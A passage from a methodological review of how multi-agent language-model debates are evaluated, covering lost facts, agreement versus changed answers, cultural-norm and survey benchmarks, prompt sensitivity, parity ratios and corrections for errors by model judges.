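The results for individual agents look even worse, with losses of 60% to 85%, but the scoring method exaggerates these losses. The score is the number of facts that appear in both the agent's original set and its latest message, divided by the number that appear in either. An agent that keeps all its own facts and adds some from its peers therefore loses points. In the forum stories, an agent started with an average of 4.3 of the 7.6 critical facts. If it then mentioned all 7.6, as it should after a good discussion, it would score only about 57%. The group figures in the table don't have this problem.

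Brevity probably explains part of the loss. The opening prompt told agents to mention all their facts, so they started near 100%. Later prompts asked for a single paragraph and told agents to keep their facts and details, but didn't list the facts again. GPT-4.1, which lost the most, also tends to write briefly. When Wan and colleagues asked for short descriptions of 100 news articles, its descriptions averaged 87 words, while Qwen's averaged 133 and Gemini's 146.

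Agents that revised alone lost far fewer facts, so the exchange seems to matter. But an agent that has to answer its peers in one paragraph has less room for facts than one that only restates its own view. Nobody has compared the two with the space for facts held constant.

In at least one case, an agent's messages got longer but included fewer facts. A woman plans to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport, and to go on holiday alone if he misses the deadline. The agent's opening message gives six facts in about 160 words. Its last message is about 200 words long but includes only two of those facts, plus one from the other agents. It no longer mentions that the passport expired in May 2018. Most of the message covers the other agents' arguments about boundaries and support.

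Most debates keep the original question in the prompt, so agents can still use a fact that no one has mentioned. Here, the printed prompt for later rounds contains the yes-or-no question, the agent's previous message and its peers' messages, but not the story. If all the agents leave a fact out of one round, it may well be forgotten, because none of them can recover it from that prompt. This loss is real but partly a result of the protocol, and keeping the story in the prompt would be a simple remedy.

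Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 assess whether the facts that remained after others had dropped out would seriously mislead a reader about the original story. It rated them as seriously misleading for 31.0% of forum stories after one round and 64.5% after three.

Wan and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They took 100 forum stories on which human voters were almost unanimous and kept those that a single model judged correctly when it had the full story. After discussion, the group's majority verdict was wrong on 19.2% of these. They attribute these errors to the lost facts, but the test can't show that. Because the single model had judged every selected story correctly, a second attempt could only match it or do worse. The agents also started with partial evidence, and presumably with assigned positions, some of them wrong. A vote among the same agents before the discussion would have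 shown how many of the errors were there from the start.

The study also measured diversity of stance, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of agents taking stance $v$. Four agents split evenly between yes and no have an entropy of 0.69. A 3 to 1 split gives 0.56 and unanimity gives 0. Among GPT-4.1 agents, entropy fell round by round. Prompting the agents to be stubborn kept it higher but made little difference to how many facts survived. A group can therefore go on disagreeing while it loses track of what the disagreement is about.

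Mixing models looked more promising. Teams of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news articles, compared with 35.7% for teams of three GPT versions. However, when every agent read every other, groups made up of copies of just one of GPT-4.1, Gemini or Qwen kept 56% on average across the three models. Most of the mixed teams' advantage may therefore come from including Gemini and Qwen, which drop fewer facts.

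### Agreeing without changing an answer

Agents often write that they agree with a peer's point, but they may not have changed their minds, so Qian measured stated agreement and answers separately. Groups of two or three agents debated 50 survey questions. The models were Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. In every turn, an agent wrote a reply, labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and gave its current answer to the survey question. The other agents saw only the reply.

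The prompt also set a tone for each turn. A friendly instruction told the agent to look for common ground, and a hostile one told it to test every position and not to agree without a substantive reason. Neutral turns had no such instruction. The results fall into five layers:

| Layer | What Qian measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agreement that the agent reports | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones |
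| B | Agreement that a model judge finds in the reply | Same label as the agent's in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| C | Whether the chosen option changes in a turn | Changed in 4.1–5.2% of turns |
| D | Strength of the position, from the model's probabilities | Chosen option stayed near certain; Qwen's support for its earlier reasoning weakened after criticism |
| E | Whether the last option differs from the first | Same in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

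Tone changed agents' written responses far more than their choices. When copies of one model debated in pairs, a hostile tone mostly turned strong agreement into qualified agreement. In pairs of models from different developers, it more often produced qualified disagreement.

One question is whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both began with "completely disagree". On a hostile turn, Terra criticised two of Inkling's reasons but still labelled its reply "strongly agree", because it shared Inkling's conclusion. Inkling accepted the criticism, rewrote its reasons and kept its option. The agents did argue, and Inkling's reasons may have improved, but a count of changed options would not capture this.

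This example is also a reason to be cautious about the 90% figure, because agents that choose the same option at the start have little reason to change it. Even without an instruction about tone, the agents strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered, so many pairs probably began close together. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found much higher rates of change, but they picked dilemmas that divide people and tested older models, so their results don't contradict Qian's.

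When Qian's agents switched, they usually conceded openly. In 55 turns, an agent strongly agreed with a message that had expressed qualified disagreement. It then changed its option every time in the same-model and same-family pairs where the change could be checked, and 55% of the time in mixed pairs. But the agreement label and the option come from the same reply, so they are hardly independent evidence that the argument worked.

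The fourth layer can detect a weaker effect. Qian showed the agent either its peer's argument or filler of similar length, then asked it to rate its own earlier position from 1 to 7. When both agents expressed qualified disagreement, Qwen's rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's rating hardly differed (6.97 after the filler and 6.84 after the argument). These ratings come from a model's next answer in one context, and the effect may not last beyond it.

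Qian also privately instructed some agents to oppose whatever message they were answering. The share of their partners' replies that expressed qualified disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%. But the partners changed their option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the intervention, so the added opposition evidently did little to make them reconsider.

Instructions about the goal of a debate can also raise or lower agreement. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT and Gemini debate the same dilemmas under different instructions. When they told the agents that consensus mattered as much as correctness, the share of debates without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3%. When they told them to focus on convincing their opponent, the share rose to 23.9%.

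### What to record

The most useful addition to any of these experiments would be a private answer from each agent before and after the exchange. The first should come from the same prompt that the debate will use, since Gemini's verdicts changed as soon as the prompt mentioned a debate. The software should save this first answer but needn't show it to anyone, including the agent that gave it. A no-peer control is also necessary, because *Not All Flips Are Conformity* found that many answers change without any peers.

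The agents' first answers can't be reconstructed after a debate. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong group decision was unanimous. Replacing a vote with one from a separate verification step corrected some decisions before the debate but had no effect after it.

An evaluator can easily vary speaking order. A pair has two possible orders and a group of three has six, so the evaluator can run them all or assign them at random. If the verdict on a dilemma depends on who spoke first, the evaluator should report that separately, because an average would hide it. The evaluator should also balance tone, as Qian did across questions and turns before generating any replies. This keeps hostile instructions from falling mostly on the hard questions.

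The evaluator should list the story's facts before the debate and count how many still appear anywhere in the group's messages, keeping the original story in every prompt. After the last round, the evaluator could separately ask each agent which facts bear on its verdict. An agent that can't name the savings and the ultimatum when asked shows a more serious loss than one that only left them out of its message.

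Reasons are harder to count. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had a model label up to five values in each message, such as honest communication or personal autonomy. They scored the overlap between two messages by dividing the number of values they shared by the number that appeared in either. Agents that agreed on a verdict scored 0.42 to 0.48 on average, and agents that disagreed scored 0.27 to 0.32. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the values also became more alike. But when two models labelled the same message, their labels overlapped by only about 0.53 to 0.55. The measure can show a trend over a thousand dilemmas, but it is too coarse to establish whether two particular agents share a reason.

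None of these measures can show that answers improve when agents converge. In Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates, 94% to 99% of initially divided groups became unanimous, compared with about 36% when the agents reconsidered alone. In their tests of where agreement comes from, groups that began with a 2 to 1 split and became unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

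## How should judgements that vary between cultures be graded?

The story of Michael's clean plate can test three different abilities. If the prompt specifies only that the dinner takes place in Egypt, the agent has to know the local norm. If the prompt adds that Egyptians leave a little food to show appreciation, the agent only has to apply that norm. If the question is what share of Egyptians would mind the clean plate, the agent has to represent the views of a population. Debate could help with one of these abilities and not the others.

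| Ability | Suitable data | What counts as a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing a norm | NormAd-ETI, with only the country named | The verdict matches the label |
| Applying a given norm | NormAd-ETI, with the norm in the prompt | The verdict follows from the norm |
| Representing a population | GlobalOpinionQA or the World Values Survey | The agents' answers match the reference distribution |

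NormAd-ETI is the set of etiquette stories from Rao and colleagues, and GlobalOpinionQA is the survey collection from Durmus and colleagues.

Models can be good at one of these and poor at another. Before choosing a judge for their debates, Ki and colleagues tested four models on the etiquette stories, with and without the norm in the prompt:

| Model | Country only | Country and norm |
|---|---|---|
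| Llama 3 70B | 58.4% | 74.1% |
| ChatGPT | 57.1% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8% | 79.2% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 50.1% | 78.9% |

The two models that did worst without the norm did best with it, so their ranking would depend heavily on which of the two results an evaluator reported.

### Who wrote the labels

The etiquette labels draw on several sources, and few of the people involved were judging their own culture. GPT-4 Turbo wrote nine stories in English for each country and category of etiquette. In three, a character follows a norm from the Cultural Atlas; in three, a character breaks one; and in three, the norm has no bearing on what happens. GPT-4 then checked that the stories matched the norms, and Rao and colleagues discarded those that failed.

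The annotators who endorsed 84.2% of the sampled items came from the United States, Mexico and India. They compared each story with its norm and with the Cultural Atlas. An annotator in Mexico could therefore confirm that the Egyptian story matched its source, but not that Egyptians would agree with it. The annotators agreed with each other moderately, with a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

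The human score of 95.6% also measures something narrower than cultural knowledge, because the two graduate students from India who read the 480 stories from around the world were given the norm. Rao and colleagues describe this version as an entailment problem, meaning that the answer follows from the text provided.

If the prompt leaves out the norm, an agent can be marked wrong for a sensible answer to a story on which the norm has no bearing. In one story, set in Mexico, Alex offers part of a meal to a friend who arrives unexpectedly. The norm attached to the story is that it is fine to compliment food whatever one thinks of it. That norm has nothing to do with sharing a meal, so the correct label is "neither". An agent that sees only the story and the word "Mexico" would sensibly answer that sharing is acceptable, and be marked wrong.

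About 31% of the stories are labelled "neither". An agent that knew every custom in all 75 countries but answered yes or no to each of these stories couldn't score above about 69%. A hint at the underlying value seems to help, since three graduate students scored above 90% on a small sample when the prompt included such a hint. A test of knowledge that names only the country would be better if it left out the "neither" stories or scored them separately.

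Surveys avoid some of these problems because the people concerned answer for themselves. The latest World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the survey's organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language.

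GlobalOpinionQA takes 353 of its 2,556 questions from that survey and the other 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) points out that most of these questions were asked in only a few countries. An evaluator who averages over all of them may be comparing Russia on one set of topics with Nigeria on another. It is safer to keep only the questions that every country in the comparison answered, though this discards most of the data.

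### Disagreement within a country

Both kinds of data use countries as a stand-in for cultures. Etiquette labels, like the forum's majority verdicts, don't show how divided people are. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with national averages.

Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can misrepresent that country's views. In one example, about 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, almost the same share as in the United States, and 42.1% said it is acceptable. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%, and cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Agents debating with that prompt would probably agree firmly on a view that most Russians don't hold.

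Evaluators can check for this by splitting the survey into smaller groups. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares models with groups in the World Values Survey such as Germans, liberals and conservatives. It counts respondents as liberal if they place themselves at 1 to 3 on a ten-point left-right scale, and as conservative if they place themselves at 8 to 10. An evaluator could split one country the same way, but with 1,000 respondents the smaller groups soon become too small to be useful.

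Matching the population's distribution of answers to each question separately isn't enough either. Suppose a population is evenly divided on two questions, and everyone who says yes to one says yes to the other. Agents that answer by tossing a separate coin for each question will match both distributions, but about half of them will give a pair of answers that nobody in the population would give.

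### Scoring well by staying near the average

A model can also look well aligned with a country by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models to answer a 24-question values survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The survey yields scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to power. The models' answers for all 20 countries clustered near the middle of the scales, so India appeared to be the best-represented country because its real scores are close to the global average.

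To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues calculate a deviation ratio. Let $h_d$ be a country's real score on dimension $d$, $\bar{h}_d$ the average over all the countries, and $D$ the average distance between the model's scores and the country's real ones. The ratio is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}|h_d - \bar{h}_d|}{D}.$$

A model that gave the global average for every country would have an $R$ of 1. In the published results, the United States scored highest at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13, and India scored 1.02. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh. For those countries, the global average would have been more accurate than the models' answers.

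Evaluators of debate should include that simple answer as a baseline. Debate tends to bring agents' answers closer together, so it could move them towards the middle and appear to improve the agents' grasp of Indian values, even if no agent contributed any knowledge of India.

Mixing models doesn't guarantee that a debate will include the missing views. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* compares nine open models before and after preference tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to give responses people like. All nine were closer to Nigerian than to American opinion before tuning and closer to American opinion afterwards. Agents in a debate can hardly correct one another if they all lean the same way.

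### Translation

All the NormAd-ETI stories are in English, so a good score shows that an agent can discuss Egyptian etiquette with an English speaker, but not how it would answer an Egyptian who asked in Arabic. Translating the stories would test that, but could also change their meaning.

Asking a question in a local language doesn't reliably produce answers that match local opinion. Durmus and colleagues had their model translate the survey questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the team checked the translations. When the questions were in Russian, the model's answers still resembled American, Canadian and European opinion more than Russian opinion. Sukiennik and colleagues found that American models matched American values better in English and Chinese values better in Chinese, while models from China showed the opposite pattern.

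A debate across languages would need a control for the effect of language. If an agent changes its answer after reading a peer's message in Arabic, the language may have influenced it as much as the argument did. The evaluator can show the same message in English to another copy of the agent and compare the two answers.

### How far the wording changes the answer

Survey researchers have long known that the order of options can affect people's answers. It also affects language models' answers, sometimes by more than the difference between countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models on 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with complete data for 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of the chosen option instead of its number. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard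 deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Asking models for reasons can also change their judgements. Khan and colleagues had the models choose between job application letters that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Requiring an explanation before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six pairs of values. The largest effect size was 0.770, for long-term against short-term thinking. Switching between comparing the letters and rating each one separately had effects of at most 0.168.

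The available options can create a preference. GPT-4o ranked some nationalities above others when it had to choose between saving lives in different countries, but it chose "no preference" every time the scale included that option. An evaluator who leaves out the neutral option in a debate may therefore record a conflict between agents that would all have chosen "no preference".

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few values predict the rest. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on some of the six survey dimensions, then compared these groupings with one based on all six. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping about as well as random ones would, both for human data and for the models. An improvement on etiquette questions is therefore weak evidence of improvement on questions about religion or authority.

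In their last test, they told models to answer as people from particular countries. The distance between models and people was 6.14 times the distance between people from different countries. With a prompt optimised on example answers, the ratio was still 1.94. They conclude that people from other countries are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model is.

That conclusion may be too strong. The human answers in this comparison are presumably national averages, since GlobalOpinionQA reports results by country. Averages over many people tend to lie near the middle of the scale, and so close to one another, while a model picks one option per question. A person from Brazil might also be far from the Brazilian average. Comparing the models with individual respondents would show how much of the gap comes from averaging.

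### Noise compared with signal

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the reliability of such answers. They asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, covering topics such as trust, religion and abortion. For model $m$ and question $q$, their noise-to-signal ratio is

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}.$$

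Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the model's answers across ten runs of the same prompt, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt. The versions combine three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of describing the respondent, such as "an average person" or "a world citizen". The denominator, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers.

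The ratio was above 1.0 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with usable data, and the highest value was 5.56. In those 49 cases, rerunning or rewording the question could change a model's answer by more than the typical difference between models.

The formula probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it adds the two kinds of noise together. If both are 0.6 and the signal is 1.0, the sum is 1.2, which counts as unreliable. Independent sources of noise combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately chose the sum as an upper bound on the noise, but fewer than 49 pairs might fail under the other formula.

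The term "cultural signal" is also misleading, because the denominator measures differences between models rather than between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer about national pride, even a little noise would produce a high ratio, however much people in Japan and Egypt disagree. A better denominator for a study of debate would be the difference between the populations the agents are meant to represent.

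The effect of tone is easier to interpret. Nguyen and Ahmad placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by how traditional or secular their values are and by how much they emphasize survival or self-expression. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11.

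A question that seems reliable overall can still be unreliable for a particular model. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable had one of the lower ratios overall, partly because several models always gave the highest rating. Yet 25 of 29 rewordings changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer.

Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, and AceGPT 7B, a model trained for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. In a debate, evaluators should record refusals separately from answers. If a peer's message leads an agent to answer a question it had refused, the group's distribution changes even though no agent has replaced one answer with another.

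### Every turn of a debate is a new prompt

These results raise a difficulty for any debate about values. Each turn lengthens the prompt, adds new wording and often changes its tone, and the final turn may ask for the answer in a different format. Any of these changes can alter the answer even if the arguments have no effect.

The evaluator can test for this by keeping the arguments the same and varying how the messages and answer options are presented. Another model can rewrite the peers' messages in a warmer or blunter tone, and the software can change the order of the messages and reverse the answer options. If an agent moves towards the Egyptian distribution under all of these versions, but not after a placebo message, the content of the messages is the most likely cause. Removing the transcript before asking the final question wouldn't work, because the agent would no longer have the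 arguments.

Suppose a debate moves the average answer by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rewriting the same messages in a friendlier tone moves it by 0.12. We could learn almost nothing about the effect of the arguments from a single run. Many runs with randomly chosen wording could still detect the 0.10 shift, because the effects of wording should mostly cancel out, leaving the effect of the arguments.

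The problem may be smaller in some debates than in survey experiments with one prompt. In Qian's debates, for example, tone had little effect on which option agents chose. It is best to measure this for each model and set of questions.

### Debates about etiquette in 75 countries

Ki and colleagues ran the main study of debate on cultural norms. They formed all 21 possible pairs from seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and had each pair debate all the NormAd-ETI stories. Some models were mainly English, while others had more training in Korean, Chinese or a range of languages, and the researchers hoped their cultural knowledge would differ.

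Debate scored higher than both models' single answers in 20 of the 21 pairs. Final accuracies ranged from 69.9% to 79.7%. This appears to be good evidence that small models can make up for one another's gaps.

But the debates tested a useful skill that is closer to careful reading than to cultural knowledge. Every prompt included a norm and stated that it "is always accurate", so the agents didn't need to know anything about Egypt to see that an empty plate breaks a rule about leaving food. The improvement was greatest on the "neither" stories, where the agent has to notice that the norm is irrelevant.

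The averages below show where the accuracy came from. Each model took part in six pairs, so the figures for models and pairs are comparable.

| Stage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, country only | 48.6% |
| One answer, with the norm | 66.9% |
| Reconsidering alone, with the norm | 68.9% |
| Individual agents after debate | 71.7% |
| Debate, disagreements settled at random | 71.8% |
| Debate, disagreements settled by the judge | 76.3% |
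| Debate, disagreements settled by the answer key | 79.8% |

Adding one sentence that stated the norm raised accuracy by 18 points. Debate then gained 9.4 points over a single answer, about half as much. Reconsidering alone produced about 1.9 of those points, the exchange between agents may have added 2.8, and the judge added the remaining 4.6.

The judge was Gemma 2 27B, the best of the four larger models at applying a given norm. It scored 79.2% by itself, and only two of the 21 debates did better, both at 79.7%. After reconsidering its answer once, it scored 80.1%, higher than any of the debates. It also saw the story and the norm when it settled a disagreement, so it could have worked out the answer itself, although it was instructed to rely only on the debate.

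Ki and colleagues argue that debate isn't merely borrowing the judge's strength, because the agents' own accuracy also rose. That is a fair point, and the 2.8 points support it. However, the comparison with reconsidering alone favours debate, which took about twice as long to run. For Llama 3 and Gemma 2, they also tested two rounds of solitary reconsideration, which took as long as a debate:

| Model | Two rounds alone | After debating the other |
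|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.8% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.2% | 76.7% |
| Average | 71.0% | 71.6% |

With running time matched, the exchange raised this pair's scores by 0.6 points on average, though Gemma's rose and Llama's fell slightly. This pair was one of two that beat the judge.

More rounds of debate didn't help these two models either. Final accuracy was 79.7% after one round, then 79.3%, 79.5%, 78.5% and 79.5% after two, three, four and five rounds. Ki and colleagues report that Llama sometimes got stuck in a loop in the longer debates.

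### What the agents did before the judge stepped in

In the study, both agents were right on 29.5% of stories before they debated and on 63.7% afterwards. As in the earlier two-question example, part of that rise is just agreement. The agents' initial accuracy was also suspiciously low. They disagreed on 56% of stories at first, so even if one of them was right in every disagreement, their average accuracy was at most 57.5%, while the same models scored 66.9% when they answered once with the same norm.

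The main difference between the two prompts is that the debate prompt also asked for a short explanation. Either the explanations made the models' answers worse, or the software failed to read some of the longer replies. In both cases, some of the apparent improvement during debate is a recovery from a low initial score.

The share of stories that both agents got wrong also rose, from 14.5% before the exchange to 17.5% after it. The judge stepped in only when the agents disagreed, so it couldn't correct cases where both gave the same wrong answer.

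The agents still disagreed on 18.8% of the stories after the debate, and the judge was right on about two-thirds of those. The judge's effect should be easiest to isolate on these stories, because the evaluator could ask it about them without showing it the debate. If it was still right about two-thirds of the time, the transcripts had not improved its accuracy.

A few other baselines would settle most of what remains:

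- The judge chooses between the agents' first answers, which separates its contribution from that of the exchange.
- The judge settles disagreements between agents that reconsidered alone, for the same number of calls.
- Several samples from the same two models go to a vote, with a budget that matches the debate's tokens.
- The agents debate with only the country named, which tests whether they can share knowledge of norms.
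- The prompt contains the norm but no country, which shows whether the country's name contributes anything.

Reversing some of the norms would also help, because it would separate knowledge of a norm from its application within a single story. If the norm in the prompt is that guests should finish everything on their plates, Michael's behaviour becomes acceptable. An agent that still answers "no" because the story is set in Egypt is relying on prior knowledge instead of the rule it was given.

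### When a parity ratio misleads

Ki and colleagues also wanted to know whether debate served different cultures equally well. They divided the 75 countries into eight groups based on the Inglehart–Welzel map and calculated

$$\text{Parity}(g) = \frac{\text{accuracy for group } g}{\text{accuracy for the baseline group}}.$$

A parity ratio of 1 means that a group does as well as the baseline, the English-speaking group, which had the highest average accuracy. Averaged over the groups, parity was 0.905 for single answers without the norm and 0.960 with it. Reconsidering alone raised it to 0.969 and debate to 0.972. As with accuracy, the norm accounted for most of the improvement.

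The parity ratio can rise even when a system gets worse for one group and no better for the other. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time for one group and 60% for another, a parity of 0.75. If accuracy for the first group falls to 66% and the second stays at 60%, parity rises to 0.91.

The ratio of the lowest national score to the highest can also fall when every country's score improves. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used language models to predict how survey respondents in 12 countries would answer. Its method raised average accuracy in every country compared with an earlier method, though by only 0.1 points in Egypt. The lowest national score rose from 47.0% to 49.3% and the highest from 58.2% to 67.8%, so the ratio fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Few people would prefer the old method for that reason, but the lower ratio does reflect uneven gains, such as 13.7 points for Britain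 and only 1.0 for Kenya.

Averaging the ratios further hides differences between cultural groups. Gemma 2 and Aya 23, one of the best pairs, had an average parity of 0.994, but scores above 1 for two groups partly offset the 0.959 for Orthodox Europe.

It would be more informative to report the accuracy of the worst-served group and the change for each group. The counts in Ki and colleagues' appendix make a rough version possible:

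| Group | Reconsidering alone | Debate with judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-Islamic | 68.6% | 75.4% | +6.8 |
| Catholic Europe | 68.8% | 75.1% | +6.3 |
| Confucian | 69.5% | 76.8% | +7.4 |
| English-speaking | 71.6% | 80.0% | +8.4 |
| Latin America | 71.1% | 77.1% | +6.0 |
| Orthodox Europe | 68.8% | 74.8% | +6.0 |
| Protestant Europe | 71.7% | 77.1% | +5.4 |
| West and South Asia | 70.8% | 78.0% | +7.2 |

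Every group gained, and the lowest score rose from 68.6% to 74.8%. But the English-speaking group gained the most, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups widened from 3.1 to 5.2 points. These figures don't exactly reproduce the published ratios, and the appendix lists more solitary decisions than seven models could have made in one pass through the stories. The table is therefore more useful as an example of what to report than as evidence about debate.

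In the same counts, both agents were right on 65.9% of stories for the Confucian group, the second-highest share of any group. The paper's text mistakenly says this group had the lowest share of correct final decisions, at 19.1%, which is the share of stories on which both agents were wrong.

Small samples make the worst group hard to identify. NormAd-ETI has about 35 stories per country, so a score of 76% for one country has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. Even the Protestant Europe group has only 113 stories, which gives a margin of about 8 points for a single pair of models. Larger groups reduce the noise but can hide how individual countries score. The African-Islamic group, for example, contains 892 of the 2,633 stories.

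Regression to the mean applies here too, so the evaluator should identify the worst group on one set of stories and measure the effect of debate on a different set.

### Simulating individual respondents

An evaluator can have agents represent individual people if a national average hides too much variation within a country. Wang and colleagues selected 480 respondents from the World Values Survey, 40 from each of 12 countries. Fourteen model-based experts summarised each person's answers on topics such as religion, migration and trust. An agent then received the combined profile and filled in the questionnaire as that person.

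The agents matched the real answers 90.78% of the time, but their profiles were based on those same answers, so this mostly tests how much information the summaries preserved. A harder test removed one topic from the profile and asked the agent to predict the answers on that topic from the rest. Accuracy fell to 57.4%, compared with 52.1% for the earlier method. The scoring also accepted any answer with the right general tendency, so exact agreement was lower still.

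The 57.4% figure is the relevant one for debate, because agents will usually discuss something that isn't in their profiles, and on such topics they will often misrepresent the person they stand for. The evaluator should leave the debate topic out of the agents' profiles and check each agent's first answer against the real respondent's before measuring how far the debate changes that answer. Wang and colleagues staged debates between simulated people, but their main scores were other models' ratings of how well each agent stayed in character.

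Real survey answers are also a problematic target after a debate, because the respondents never heard the arguments and some might have changed their minds if they had. An agent that moves away from its respondent's original answer could be failing to represent that person or responding as they would have. Only a survey of people before and after a similar discussion could distinguish the two.

### Learning a norm during a debate

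Agents could also learn an unfamiliar norm from the other participants, but none of these benchmarks tests this ability. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studied it with 48 invented norms, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". The norms were arbitrary, so an agent was unlikely to have learned them in training.

In each experiment, a small newcomer model debated exam questions with two agents that already followed the norm. If the newcomer's message broke the norm, the others replied only "No response" instead of sharing their reasoning. The newcomer could learn the norm from the others' behaviour and from when they answered it. It had an incentive to learn because access to their reasoning improved its accuracy.

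Even with a leading model, agents that had only a record of the last ten debates rarely followed the norm, and their accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. They did much better with an extra component that analysed the other agents' messages and edited the newcomer's messages to match, though the results varied widely between norms and models.

When one established agent kept adding a symbol or word unrelated to the norm, the newcomer's edited messages often included it too, and the setups that followed the real norm best tended to copy the most. Wynn and colleagues then limited replies to 200 words and gave the established agents habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. In nearly every setup, both accuracy and norm-following fell sharply. They conclude that the models kept copying even when it hurt their performance. That seems likely, although the sonnets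 may also have made the real norm harder to spot.

These norms are rules of style, enforced by silence, and most cultural norms are less simple and less strict. But the design has an advantage over NormAd-ETI because the evaluator knows exactly what the norm is and that the newcomer didn't start with it. The same approach could work for etiquette. One agent would receive an invented rule about dinner parties, the others would have to learn it through discussion, and the evaluator would then give them new stories to judge. Adding a few irrelevant habits to the first agent's messages would show whether the others had learned the rule or merely copied the agent.

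## When can a language model do the grading?

The story about Michael's plate has a label, so software can score an agent's verdict on it. Open-ended answers, such as one about what people usually eat for breakfast or a paragraph of advice about the trip to Florida, have no label, so someone has to read each one. Researchers usually give that job to a language model because there are so many answers. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of answering 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese, using three models. This produced 2,400 answers, and eight model judges gave 19,200 verdicts on them.

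These judges grade finished answers from outside the system under test, whereas the judge that settled disagreements in Ki and colleagues' debates was part of that system.

### A gain made of judging errors

Suppose half the answers are good with or without debate, so debate has achieved nothing. The judge accepts 90% of the good answers either way. It accepts 20% of the bad answers written without debate, but 30% of those written with it, because debate makes bad answers longer, more hedged and more balanced in tone.

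| Per 100 answers | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without debate | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 55% |
| With debate | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% |

The five-point gain consists entirely of judging errors. A larger test wouldn't remove it, and would only make the wrong number look more certain.

People can expose the error by grading a random sample from each arm. Let $\theta$ be the true share of good answers, $q_1$ the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and $q_0$ the share of bad answers that it rejects. The judge's score is then $p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

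$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Rogan and Gladen devised it in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives 0.35/0.70 = 50% without debate and 0.30/0.60 = 50% with debate, so the gain disappears.

Each arm needs its own sample for measuring the judge's errors. If the evaluator measured them only on the answers written without debate, the corrected score for the debated answers would be 0.40/0.70, or 57%, and the false gain would grow from five points to seven.

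*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real case of this, though it compares two models rather than two arms of a debate study. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a Mistral Large judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them. With separate error rates for each model, the same formula gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to show which model was more accurate.

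Fiedler also tried another method, PPI++, which put the correct model ahead. It starts from the average human grade in the sample, then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's average score on all the answers and its average score on the sample. The fraction is smaller when the judge is poor. But PPI++ put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times its true lead, so a formula can't be relied on to correct fully for a judge this poor.

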